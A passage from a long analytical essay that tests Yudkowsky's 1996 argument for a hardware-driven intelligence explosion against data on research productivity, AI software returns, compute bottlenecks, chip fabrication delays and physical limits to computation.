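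Kitchen objected that computers were already helping to design computers. Engineers used programs to describe circuits, route the wiring, check the design rules and simulate how a chip would behave and heat up. Each generation of machines ran better versions of these programs, which helped engineers design the next generation. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The two-year doubling therefore came from a growing research effort, and Kitchen saw no reason to assume each doubling took the same amount of work. He expected intelligent machines to produce a curve much like the existing one, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

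He was right that if research effort grows while the doubling time stays steady, each doubling takes more work. But once AIs do the research, the doubling time stays constant only if the work per doubling grows at one particular rate.

### How fast the work can grow

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* subjective years, and each later doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The *n*th doubling then takes *T* × *r*^(*n*−1) subjective years. By that stage the AIs think 2^(*n*−1) times as fast as people, so the calendar time is *T* × (*r*/2)^(*n*−1). Each wait is *r*/2 times the previous one, and if *r* is below 2 the waits add up to

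*T*/(1 − *r*/2).

When *r* is 1, the total time is 2*T*, or four years in Yudkowsky's argument. When *r* is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed and growth is exponential, as in ordinary Moore's law. When *r* is above 2, growth is slower than exponential. In the table, the first doubling takes two years.

| Work per doubling, compared with the last (*r*) | Wait, compared with the last | Years to infinity | Years to a millionfold increase |
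|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 1.15 | 57.5% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 8 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 40 | 26 |
| 2 | 100% | never | 40 |
| 2.1 | 105% | never | 66 |
| 3 | 150% | never | about 13,000 |

Whether the formula reaches infinity depends on whether *r* is above or below 2, but the early part of the curve does not change sharply at that threshold. For anyone interested in large finite changes, the difference between an *r* near 1 and an *r* near 2 matters more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.1.

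The threshold is more intuitive if we consider a human team that never grows or gets faster. If *r* is 2, each doubling adds twice as much speed as the last and takes the team twice as long, so the speed of its computers grows linearly. If *r* is below 2, speed eventually grows faster than linearly. If AIs running on the computers they design replace the team, growth becomes exponential when *r* is 2 and hyperbolic when *r* stays below 2.

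Kurzweil once defended the value of exactly 2, more or less by accident. Yudkowsky recalled asking him why his chart extended Moore's law at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a billion human brains. Kurzweil's off-the-cuff answer seemed to be that better chips might become harder to invent at the same rate as machines became better at inventing them. Yudkowsky asked why that should be true. A constant doubling time requires the two rates to match, and it is hard to think of a reason they would, since they are unrelated.

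### Whether better tools change the answer

Kitchen's constant doubling time for AIs also requires *r* to be 2. Better tools and extra designers would together have had to double the research effort each time computer power doubled. That would have been roughly a thousandfold increase in the twenty years before his post, but he gave no figures.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that computers from ten years in the future would cut Intel's doubling time only from eighteen months to about seventeen, which implies that tools contribute far less. Each of the nearly seven doublings in those ten years would make the engineers less than 1% faster, so Kitchen's feedback would raise *r* by only about 0.01.

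That guess may well be too low. Yudkowsky told the commenter who challenged it that Intel would link many old machines together and spend more on computers. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real difficulty. Neither had data from a chip company.

The size of the effect matters less than it seems, however, because AI designers would have the tools too. If every doubling of computer power gives human designers tools that make them 20% more productive, then the historical work per doubling, measured in unaided human effort, is 20% higher than a count of designers suggests. But AIs would gain the same 20% at each doubling, on top of thinking twice as fast, so the two effects cancel. That leaves the growth in the number of designers. The cancellation may not be perfect, since a faster computer saves little time on a simulation that already takes only a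 second.

Hanson objected more broadly, in the comments on the 2008 post, that a loop in which each factor encourages the next doesn't always produce accelerating growth. He called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out items found in even the simplest models of economic growth. Yudkowsky agreed that such loops don't necessarily accelerate. By then they disagreed mainly about whether the feedback in chip research would fizzle out.

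### The research effort behind Moore's law

Ten years earlier, Hanson had tried to test the idea against history. He read the essay as claiming that the pace of hardware progress was proportional to the amount of thinking devoted to it, but he wasn't sure whose thinking Yudkowsky meant. If it was everyone's, history contradicted the idea, because the human population had grown enormously over long periods in which computers did not improve at all. If it was only that of hardware researchers, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion to their growing numbers, but over the previous half century it had not. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures.

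The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the pace had stayed at about one doubling every two years, the work per doubling had also risen about eighteenfold. Hanson was right, and Yudkowsky's premise of constant work is false for the period in which Moore's law was most reliable.

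An eighteenfold rise in the work per doubling changes the conclusion surprisingly little. There were about 21 two-year doublings between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, so the work grew by a factor of 18^(1/21), or about 1.15, with each one. The formula then gives 2/(1 − 0.575), or 4.7 years instead of four. The difference is small because AIs that speed up with their chips become about two million times as fast over the same 21 doublings.

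An earlier version of the paper, by Bloom and colleagues (2017), gives annual rates that lead to the same answer. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, while research productivity, the amount of progress per researcher, fell by about 6.8% a year. To keep progress steady, the industry had to increase research effort as fast as productivity fell. Effort therefore grew much more slowly than density, so each doubling of density required much less than a doubling of effort. In general, *r* is below 2 whenever output grows faster than research productivity falls.

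Most of the economy does much worse by this test. In the same study, research productivity in seed yields fell by about 5% a year. If a field's output grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and a 5% annual fall in research productivity over that time makes the next doubling take almost six times as much work. Across the United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without producing faster growth. Chips are unusual, and a ratio below 2 is not guaranteed for research in general.

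A comment on the study, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objected to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The writer saw no reason why the number of people who had doubled the original density should be able to double the new one. This is partly a dispute about units, because each additional transistor now takes far less research than it did in 1970, while each doubling takes more. Yudkowsky's premise is about doublings, so Bloom and colleagues measured the right thing for testing it. But the comment shows how strong the premise was, since he assumed that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take no more work than the first doubling.

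### Why extra researchers differ from faster ones

The figure of 4.7 years is based on the assumption that eighteen times as many researchers achieve as much as one team thinking for eighteen times as long. But researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. If, as a result, they achieve only what one team would in about 4.2 times as long (the square root of 18), then *r* is about 1.07 and the total falls to 4.3 years. In this respect the chip data make the AIs' task look harder than it would be.

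Yudkowsky has often relied on this difference. In the 2013 paper he cited the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He added that one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones in turn, but several slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one. He also suspected that social factors in science reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers join. Some of the apparent fall in productivity would then come from crowding instead of harder problems. If he is right, a small and very fast group would avoid part of the fall.

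Other features of the data suggest the opposite. Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of the money paid for laboratories and equipment. Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster, so we can learn little about *r* from any part of the eighteenfold increase that went on equipment, but a good deal about delays that the AIs would still face.

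The study measured chip density, but the argument depends on how fast the AIs run. In Tuomi's figures, instructions per second took somewhat more than three years to double. If the same eighteenfold rise in effort had produced a doubling of speed only every three years, there would have been about 14 doublings instead of 21. Then *r* would be about 1.23, and the total, starting from a three-year doubling, would be nearly eight years. So the result depends more on whether one counts density or speed than on whether the work per doubling was constant.

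Bloom and colleagues suggested that research productivity may have fallen so quickly in semiconductors because the field expanded so much and its researchers used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, then as the formula assumes, difficulty depends on how much progress has already been made rather than on the date, and AIs that progressed faster would also reach the harder problems sooner. The record covers only the 21 doublings that human engineers completed. The AIs would start with the 22nd or later, and no data show that the ratio stays at 1.15 from there.

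### From diminishing returns to "cognitive reinvestment"

In November 1999, shortly after presenting equations of his own that led to a singularity, Finney explained why he doubted this approach. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste part of their effort. Bill Brown, another subscriber, replied that returns would not diminish "anytime soon". He thought building faster computers was more like making factories more efficient, where there are many ways around a physical obstacle, than like making aeroplanes faster.

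Hanson thought that both were reinventing fifty years of research on economic growth. Anyone can write down equations with or without a singularity, he argued, and the best guide is to see which equations have explained past growth. He offered a standard form as an example:

*dY/dt* = *F*₁^*a*₁ × *F*₂^*a*₂ × …

*Y* is total output, and each *F* is a factor that contributes to growth, such as technology, population or physical capital. Each exponent *a* is below 1, so increasing one factor alone brings diminishing returns. But if the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns.

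Suppose there are two factors, thinking and factories, each with an exponent of 0.6. If only thinking grows in proportion to output, output grows at a rate proportional to *Y*^0.6, which is slower than exponential. If both do, the rate is proportional to *Y*^1.2, and output reaches infinity in finite time. Hanson concluded that the question was whether a newly growing factor would raise the sum of the growing factors' exponents above 1. His model therefore leaves Yudkowsky's conclusion possible, but under stricter conditions than the 1996 argument set. Thinking must either have an exponent above 1 by itself or cause enough of the other factors to grow too.

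Yudkowsky's 2013 paper asked much the same question in new terms. He called it the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power an AI gains by spending its present thinking power on improving itself. For illustration he used the first nuclear reactor, in which everything depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1, the reaction dies away. Slightly above 1, it grows steadily, and far above 1, it explodes. He described a matching view of AI for each case:

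- In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, and self-improvement soon stops paying.
- In the "intelligence combustion", a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, AIs gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy.
- In the "intelligence explosion", which he favoured, an AI reinvests its gains so quickly and profitably that it leaves human growth rates far behind.

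This framing improved on the 1996 argument by treating the return on research as something to investigate rather than assume, and by covering larger brains and better programs as well as faster processors. Yudkowsky also accepted that no single growth law fits everything. Chess programs had improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially, but Intel's exponentially growing investment had produced exponentially faster chips.

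Yudkowsky still thought that Moore's law offered an important hint. He argued that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made slower-than-exponential progress. This is correct if the research team stays the same size, since computer power then grows at most linearly when *r* is 2 or more. But a team that doubled in size with every doubling of computer power would produce a perfect Moore's law with *r* at 2, so the argument fails for a growing team.

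The hint therefore depends on how quickly the research effort grew. Yudkowsky noted that computing power had grown faster than Intel's investment in it. A footnote credits his colleague Carl Shulman with observing that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people, presumably the number it would have needed if its staff had grown as fast as computing power. Later figures from Bloom and colleagues support Yudkowsky's point, at least for chips.

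### Estimates for AI software

Recent work on the same question mostly concerns software, because an AI company can use a better program almost immediately but has to wait for a factory to make a better chip. Researchers estimate the return to research, which is how many times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if the return is above 1. If twice the researchers counts as twice the work, *r* = 2^(1/return), so a return of 1 corresponds to *r* = 2. Chip density grew 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8% a year, which gives a return of about 5.

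Forethought, a research organisation, collected estimates for several kinds of software in March 2025. Most came from Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared the fall in computing needed to train a system of a given quality with growth in the number of authors publishing in the field. The central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess was higher, about 1 to 4. It allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after a system's main training, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Those allowances are judgements, and without them several estimates are close to the threshold.

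Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used similar methods for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two span the threshold. They considered the available measures of both research effort and progress very poor and called for experiments.

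Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what these central estimates would mean if AIs did all the research. The doublings would follow the same pattern as in Li and colleagues' example. The first would take four and a half months, and each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

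The estimates behind this calculation, averaged over the three fields, imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, which looks doubtful. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists usually assume the rate at most doubles, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work ("stepping on toes"). If the rate exactly doubled and the return stayed the same, progress would still accelerate, with each doubling taking 82% as long as the last and the tenfold acceleration taking nearly two years. The odd 2.6 figure is a sign of how noisy the data are.

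Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true return might be lower or higher than estimated. AI companies were rapidly buying more computing power during the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on it. Epoch AI similarly warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help most in very large training runs, and much of the rest from better data. If so, the return would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. The return could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and because a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of additional ordinary ones.

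*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks at inputs to the leading AI companies rather than at the people who publish papers. It assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, as do staff and computing for experiments, which gives a return of 1, exactly on the threshold. The result is sensitive to the efficiency figure. Among the estimates the paper cites, one has efficiency at the largest scale growing 2.5-fold a year, which would give a return of about 0.8, and another has it growing tenfold, which would give about 2.1.

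The table collects the central estimates and converts each into the work ratio of the 1996 argument.

| Technology | Source | Return to research | Work ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | Bloom and colleagues | about 5 | 1.15 |
| Graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 | Forethought | about 5 | 1.15 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Forethought | 3.5 | 1.22 |
| Image recognition | Forethought | 1.4 | 1.64 |
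| Linear programming | Forethought | 1.1 | 1.88 |
| Computer chess | Forethought | 0.8 | 2.38 |
| Three fields of AI | Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.78 to 1.44 |
| Algorithms at leading AI companies | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 2 |

Hardware is well inside the range in which Yudkowsky's conclusion follows. AI software is close to the edge of that range, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which side it is on. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for hardware, because research spending on chips includes equipment that faster minds would still have to wait for.

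These returns describe what happens once AIs do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how much a better model speeds up its developers now, when AIs do part of the research. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. With a return of 1, progress would accelerate without additional staff or computers if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since the arrival of AI agents that write code was 9% per point. That is about 60% of the required gain, and they thought the gain per point was rising.

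Progress could be fast even with a return below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates the jump in speed when AIs take over the research from the return, which determines whether the pace then rises or falls. In an example from the earlier Forethought report, the return is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI software would double about thirty times in the first year, with each doubling taking longer than the last. By the report's rough estimate, software now doubles about four times a year.

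Most of these models also assume that better software adds researchers, whereas Yudkowsky assumed that the researchers would get faster. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued that progress might stall even with millions of automated researchers, because someone has to divide up their work and combine the results. This is a serious problem for the newer models but less so for the 1996 argument, in which a single group could do the same steps in order, only faster.

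Hanson's other point, that computing power is not smartness, applies to both versions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes the assumption that enough weak researchers add up to a strong one. If that were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Speeding the students up wouldn't solve this if there are ideas they would never have. The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress: getting more research done with a given amount of computing, and being able to do a larger share of research tasks.

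Ord agrees that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. Yudkowsky defended his argument in the same way in 1998. Both defences work only if the assumed return on labour alone is no higher than the real one.

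## Fabrication, parallel hardware and the limits of physics

Suppose every doubling takes two subjective years of research, with no increase in difficulty. Computing power still reaches infinity after four years only if better computers always make the AIs think faster, everything else in the cycle speeds up with them, and computers can keep improving forever. People have questioned all three conditions.

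### Faster minds or more minds

Eugene Leitl (1996), another subscriber to the Extropians list, objected to the argument two days after Yudkowsky posted it. He denied that computer power was doubling every two years and thought the technology was "in the saturation zone already". Processors were improving, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory, was "rising hardly at all". Designers worked around this by storing copies of data close to the processor and predicting which instructions would come next. This helped some programs much more than others, so Leitl found modern machines unpredictable. He expected one more jump when massively parallel computers, with many processors working at once, became mainstream. After that, chipmakers would reach the limits of photolithography, the use of light to print circuits, and everyone would have to wait for nanotechnology.

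Saturation came later than Leitl thought. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that single-processor speed grew about a hundredfold per decade until 2004. That is one doubling every eighteen months, about twice the pace that Tuomi found for instructions per second. It also found that speeds on standard test programs, which measure how quickly a computer finishes a fixed piece of work, grew by more than 50% a year over the same period. After 2004, single-processor speed grew only about twofold per decade.

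Heat limited clock speeds. A chip's power consumption rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2006, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). Very small transistors leak current and need a minimum voltage to switch, which in practice held clock speeds to around 4 GHz. In 2005, the industry had still planned for chips well above 20 GHz by 2013. The number of transistors kept growing, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip.

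Parallel hardware matters for the doubling series because a computer with twice as many processors running at the old speed can run twice as many AIs, but each AI still needs two calendar years to do two subjective years of thinking. Hutter noted that a larger society of software minds may produce more inventions per year, although none of its members thinks faster.

If the AIs can divide the research perfectly, the series is unchanged. Two teams finish a doubling in one year, four teams finish the next in six months, and the total is still four years. But some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose this is true of half the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and no number of AIs can bring a doubling below one year. After ten years they have completed eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, compared with five doublings, or 32-fold,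 under ordinary Moore's law.

If only a tenth of the work is sequential, computing power can double 32 times in ten years, a four-billion-fold increase. But each doubling still takes at least about ten weeks, so computing power is finite on every date. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is that the sequential part of a job limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at the same time. In a hard one, each number depends on others, so extra people don't help. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the motion of many interacting particles is also inherently sequential, because a simulation has to work out each moment from the one before. Chip designers use simulations, so some of their work may be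 sequential too.

How much the argument of Liu and colleagues limits the gains from parallel hardware is an open question. It applies to the hardest cases of each problem, and they accept that practical cases may have shortcuts or good approximate answers. It also assumes that some problems a single processor can solve efficiently gain little from extra processors, which computer scientists widely believe but have not proved.

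Yudkowsky could answer that a single mind can use parallel hardware too. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, all working at once. Leitl estimated that a 1996 PC was equivalent to about 100 neurons running in real time, so roughly a billion PCs could in principle run one brain at human speed. With ten billion PCs, each would simulate only ten neurons and could do so faster.

The speedup from parallel hardware also has a limit. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, and a 4 GHz processor completes four million cycles in a thousandth of a second. Even if a processor could update a neuron in one cycle, and signals between processors took no time, the simulated brain would run at most four million times as fast as a human one, which is about 22 doublings. The real limit must be much lower, because each update takes many cycles and the processors have to exchange signals. Parallel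 hardware could therefore support part of Yudkowsky's series of doublings, perhaps a large part, but beyond that point extra processors would only add more minds, not faster ones.

Today's language models do most of the calculation for each word in parallel, but they write out their reasoning one word at a time, and each word depends on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues urge hardware designers to build faster processors that spend less time moving data, instead of only more parallel ones. Leitl made much the same complaint about memory.

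### Delays that faster thinking cannot shorten

Manufacturing affects the series in the same way as sequential work. Suppose that three months of each two-year doubling go on making the chips, however fast the designers think, and that the other 21 months are research. The first doubling takes 24 months. For the second, the AIs do the research in 10.5 months but the factory still needs three, which makes 13.5. The third takes 8.25 months, and later waits shrink towards three months without ever reaching it. The first *N* doublings take

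*N*/4 + 3.5 × (1 − 1/2^*N*) years.

In ten years the AIs complete 26 doublings, which makes their computers about 67 million times as fast. Under ordinary Moore's law, the computers would have become 32 times as fast.

Any fixed minimum delay per doubling, however short, prevents computing power from reaching infinity in finite time. If each doubling takes at least *d* years, *N* doublings take at least *N* × *d* years, so only a finite number can happen before any given date. Growth speeds up at first and then settles into an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of *d*. The table shows how much the length of the delay matters.

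| Fixed part of each two-year doubling | Doublings in ten years | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit after four years | infinite |
| 1 month | 74 | about 2 × 10^22 |
| 3 months | 26 | about 67 million |
| 6 months | 14 | 16,384 |
| 1 year | 8 | 256 |
| 18 months | 6 | 64 |
| 2 years (ordinary Moore's law) | 5 | 32 |

Three months is optimistic for real chips. An advanced chip typically spends three months or more in the factory, and packaging and testing add several weeks. A new factory takes roughly two to four years to build and equip. If the AIs had to wait for a new factory at every doubling, each doubling would take at least two years, so they would do no better than ordinary Moore's law however fast they thought.

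These delays add less time if the stages overlap. Chipmakers start building a factory before the chips it will make are ready for production, and AIs could likewise keep designing while they wait for chips. In the three-month example, if the AIs begin each new design as soon as they finish the last and move onto each generation of chips when it arrives, the 26th doubling arrives after about four years and nine months instead of ten years.

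Even with overlapping work, computing power never becomes infinite, because during any three-month period the AIs run only on chips whose designs were finished before the period began. The overlap also requires the AIs to design seventeen generations ahead of anything they could have tested, since they are only just receiving the ninth generation of chips when they finish the 26th design. Designers who learn from each generation before starting the next would be closer to the ten-year figure.

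Factories can also make more chips without waiting for a better design. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. That is much faster than Moore's law, but more chips mainly allow more minds, not faster ones. The chips also need buildings and electricity, and local politics can delay both. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

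In the 1990s the usual answer to slow factories was nanotechnology. Machines that assembled products molecule by molecule might make new computers in minutes. Drexler's figure of about 1,000 seconds for a bacterium to copy itself roughly indicates the speed that nanotechnology's supporters had in mind. If making each new generation of computers added 1,000 seconds, computing power would still not reach infinity in finite time, because the AIs could complete at most 86 doublings a day. But the first hundred doublings would take only about 28 hours longer than in Yudkowsky's version.

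Nanotechnology would therefore overcome the objection that factories make the growth slow, but not the objection that they keep it finite. It is also not yet available, and chipmakers still print their circuits with light thirty years after Leitl's post.

### Whether scarce computing power would stall AI research

An AI company can start using a better program without waiting for a chip factory. But its researchers still need computers to run experiments, and recent studies have examined whether a limited supply of computers would slow progress even with a very large number of AI researchers.

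Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the companies' shift from staff to computing, as computing became cheaper relative to wages, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily staff and computing can replace each other. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for scarce computing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of computers eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

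Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so scarce computing would not prevent an explosion. Their second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI systems. Such experiments became more expensive as the systems grew, and this model gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as research advances, and in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves.

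Whitfill and Wu didn't think it was obvious which model was right, and the data can't show which is. They lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so they warned that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumed ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

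Cunningham and colleagues consider limited computing power some of the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. One reason they give is that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. In an extreme model in their appendix, better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power for training to use them. In that model, if a company stopped adding computers, its systems would stop improving, even if AI researchers kept producing better algorithms.

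*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the chance of an intelligence explosion if the number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed. Progress accelerated without end in 49% of its simulations. The model includes the computing needed to run the AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments and for training new systems, so 49% is probably too high if either is a serious bottleneck.

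Studies of how AI agents spend their time when doing research give more direct evidence. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took 67% to 83% of the total time. Agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) spent between 35% and 95% of their time waiting for training runs or grading. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) could edit its code in under a minute, while training took minutes to days. The wait for a free machine on the shared computers it used was often longer still.

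By Amdahl's law, if 67% of research time is waiting, even infinitely fast thinking makes the research only 1.5 times as fast. If 83% is waiting, the research becomes only 1.2 times as fast. These are pessimistic readings of the first study, because an agent may do some of its thinking during the experimental stage. The researchers also repeated some tests with more powerful chips and concluded that computing power wasn't limiting the agent, because its scores fell slightly on average. So the stage that takes longest doesn't always limit the quality of the results.

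Experiments run on computers are a less serious obstacle to the 1996 argument than factories are, because the experiments speed up when computers do. A training run that takes a day on one machine takes half a day on a machine twice as fast. This advantage disappears if researchers use each faster machine to run a larger experiment, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

### The limits of physics

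In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, written for Hanson, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford said that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. A resistive term in an equation of motion represents something like friction. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and power failures would interrupt any runaway process.

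Benford was right that some resistive term can always remove an infinity, but an ordinary one may be too weak. The smooth curve through Yudkowsky's doublings follows *ds/dt* = *s*²/4, where *s* is the AIs' speed. Suppose that breakdowns cost the AIs speed at a rate of 10% a year:

*ds/dt* = *s*²/4 − *s*/10.

Each time the speed doubles, the growth term becomes four times as large but the loss only twice as large. The breakdowns therefore matter less and less, and speed becomes infinite after 5.1 years instead of four. To prevent this, the resistance has to catch up with the growth. A maximum speed *M* does so:

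*ds/dt* = (*s*²/4)(1 − *s*/*M*).

While *s* is far below *M*, the curve is almost the same as Yudkowsky's. It then levels off at *M*.

Physics provides several possible values for the maximum. One comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the principle follows because information has to go somewhere. When a computer erases a bit, the information passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature. At that temperature, one megawatt allows about 3.5 × 10^26 erasures per second. If every operation erases one bit, this is 3.5 billion times Yudkowsky's figure of 10^17 for the brain, or about 32 doublings.

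Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so need not release heat. Lloyd accepted this in principle, but he expected every real computer to release some heat, partly because it has to get rid of its errors. A reversible computer might still go well beyond 32 doublings without using more power.

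Lloyd's own limit comes from quantum mechanics and applies to reversible computers too. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 112 doublings above the brain. The total is the same whether the energy is divided among a few fast processors or many slow ones.

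Nobody expects to build this machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compared the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even at one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimated a limit of about 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. Gravity may lower the limit for the first machine. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for sequential computing, the kind that makes a single mind faster.

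The table shows how little time Yudkowsky's original series would have left when it reached each limit.

| Limit | Operations per second | Doublings above 10^17 | Time left before infinity (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, one megawatt | 3.5 × 10^26 | 32 | 0.04 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 76 | 10^−15 |
| Lloyd's limit with the gravitational correction, sequential computing | 5 × 10^41 | 82 | 2 × 10^−17 |
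| Lloyd's limit, one kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | 112 | 2 × 10^−26 |

The speed of light would interfere before most of these. After 56 halvings, a two-year doubling period is down to 0.9 nanoseconds, in which light travels less than 30 centimetres. In that time the AIs would have to do two subjective years of research, build a new computer and move onto it. Signal travel time is therefore another fixed delay, unless the AIs, their computers and their factory all shrink at every doubling.

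The speed of light also favours parallel computers. A signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross Lloyd's one-litre machine as a bit takes to flip, so most of the machine's parts must work without waiting for signals from the rest. Compressing the machine makes it more sequential, but it becomes fully sequential only when it is compressed into a black hole. Leitl's complaint about memory also applies here. Lloyd calculated that reading a memory of 10^23 bits, about one bit per atom, through a single channel at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

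Using more matter raises total computing power but doesn't make it infinite in finite time. If a civilisation spread outwards at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth at any rate.

Hutter agreed that the laws of physics would probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he argued that today's computers are extremely far from those limits, and that turning the planet into the best possible computers would still produce a vastly different world. He thought people could reasonably treat that as an approximation to a singularity. He also accepted that engineering difficulties might stop the process much earlier, with far less dramatic results.

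His reply deals well with the ceilings, since even the lowest in the table leaves room for a 3.5-billion-fold increase, but it leaves out how long the increase would take. Hutter expected AIs to design better factories as well as better computers, so that manufacturing would accelerate too. If the first doubling took two years and every doubling included a fixed three months in the factory, the AIs would reach Landauer's limit for a megawatt after eleven and a half years, instead of the four it would take if manufacturing accelerated. With a fixed year in the factory, they would need 34 years.

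## What happened to the forecast dates and the doubling times

Yudkowsky's letter of November 1996 implied that computers would match the brain in the autumn of 2021 and that their power would become infinite about three years later. Both dates have passed without AIs that could take over the research, although the hardware arrived ahead of schedule.

### When the largest computers reached 10^17

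The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight passed Yudkowsky's figure for the brain, 10^17 operations per second, in June 2016, but only in theoretical peak speed. That is the speed a machine would reach if every part worked at full speed all the time. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year, gives TaihuLight's peak as 125 petaflops, or 1.25 × 10^17 operations per second (*No.1 from June 2016 until November 2017*). The American machine Summit passed 10^17 in an actual test two years later, reaching 122.3 petaflops on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of equations (TOP500, 2018).

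Summit therefore arrived more than three years early. Going from Yudkowsky's starting figure of 10^12 to Summit's speed took 16.9 doublings over 21 years and seven months, or one every 15 months. The largest machines doubled in speed faster than the eighteen months he assumed, although single processors took longer.

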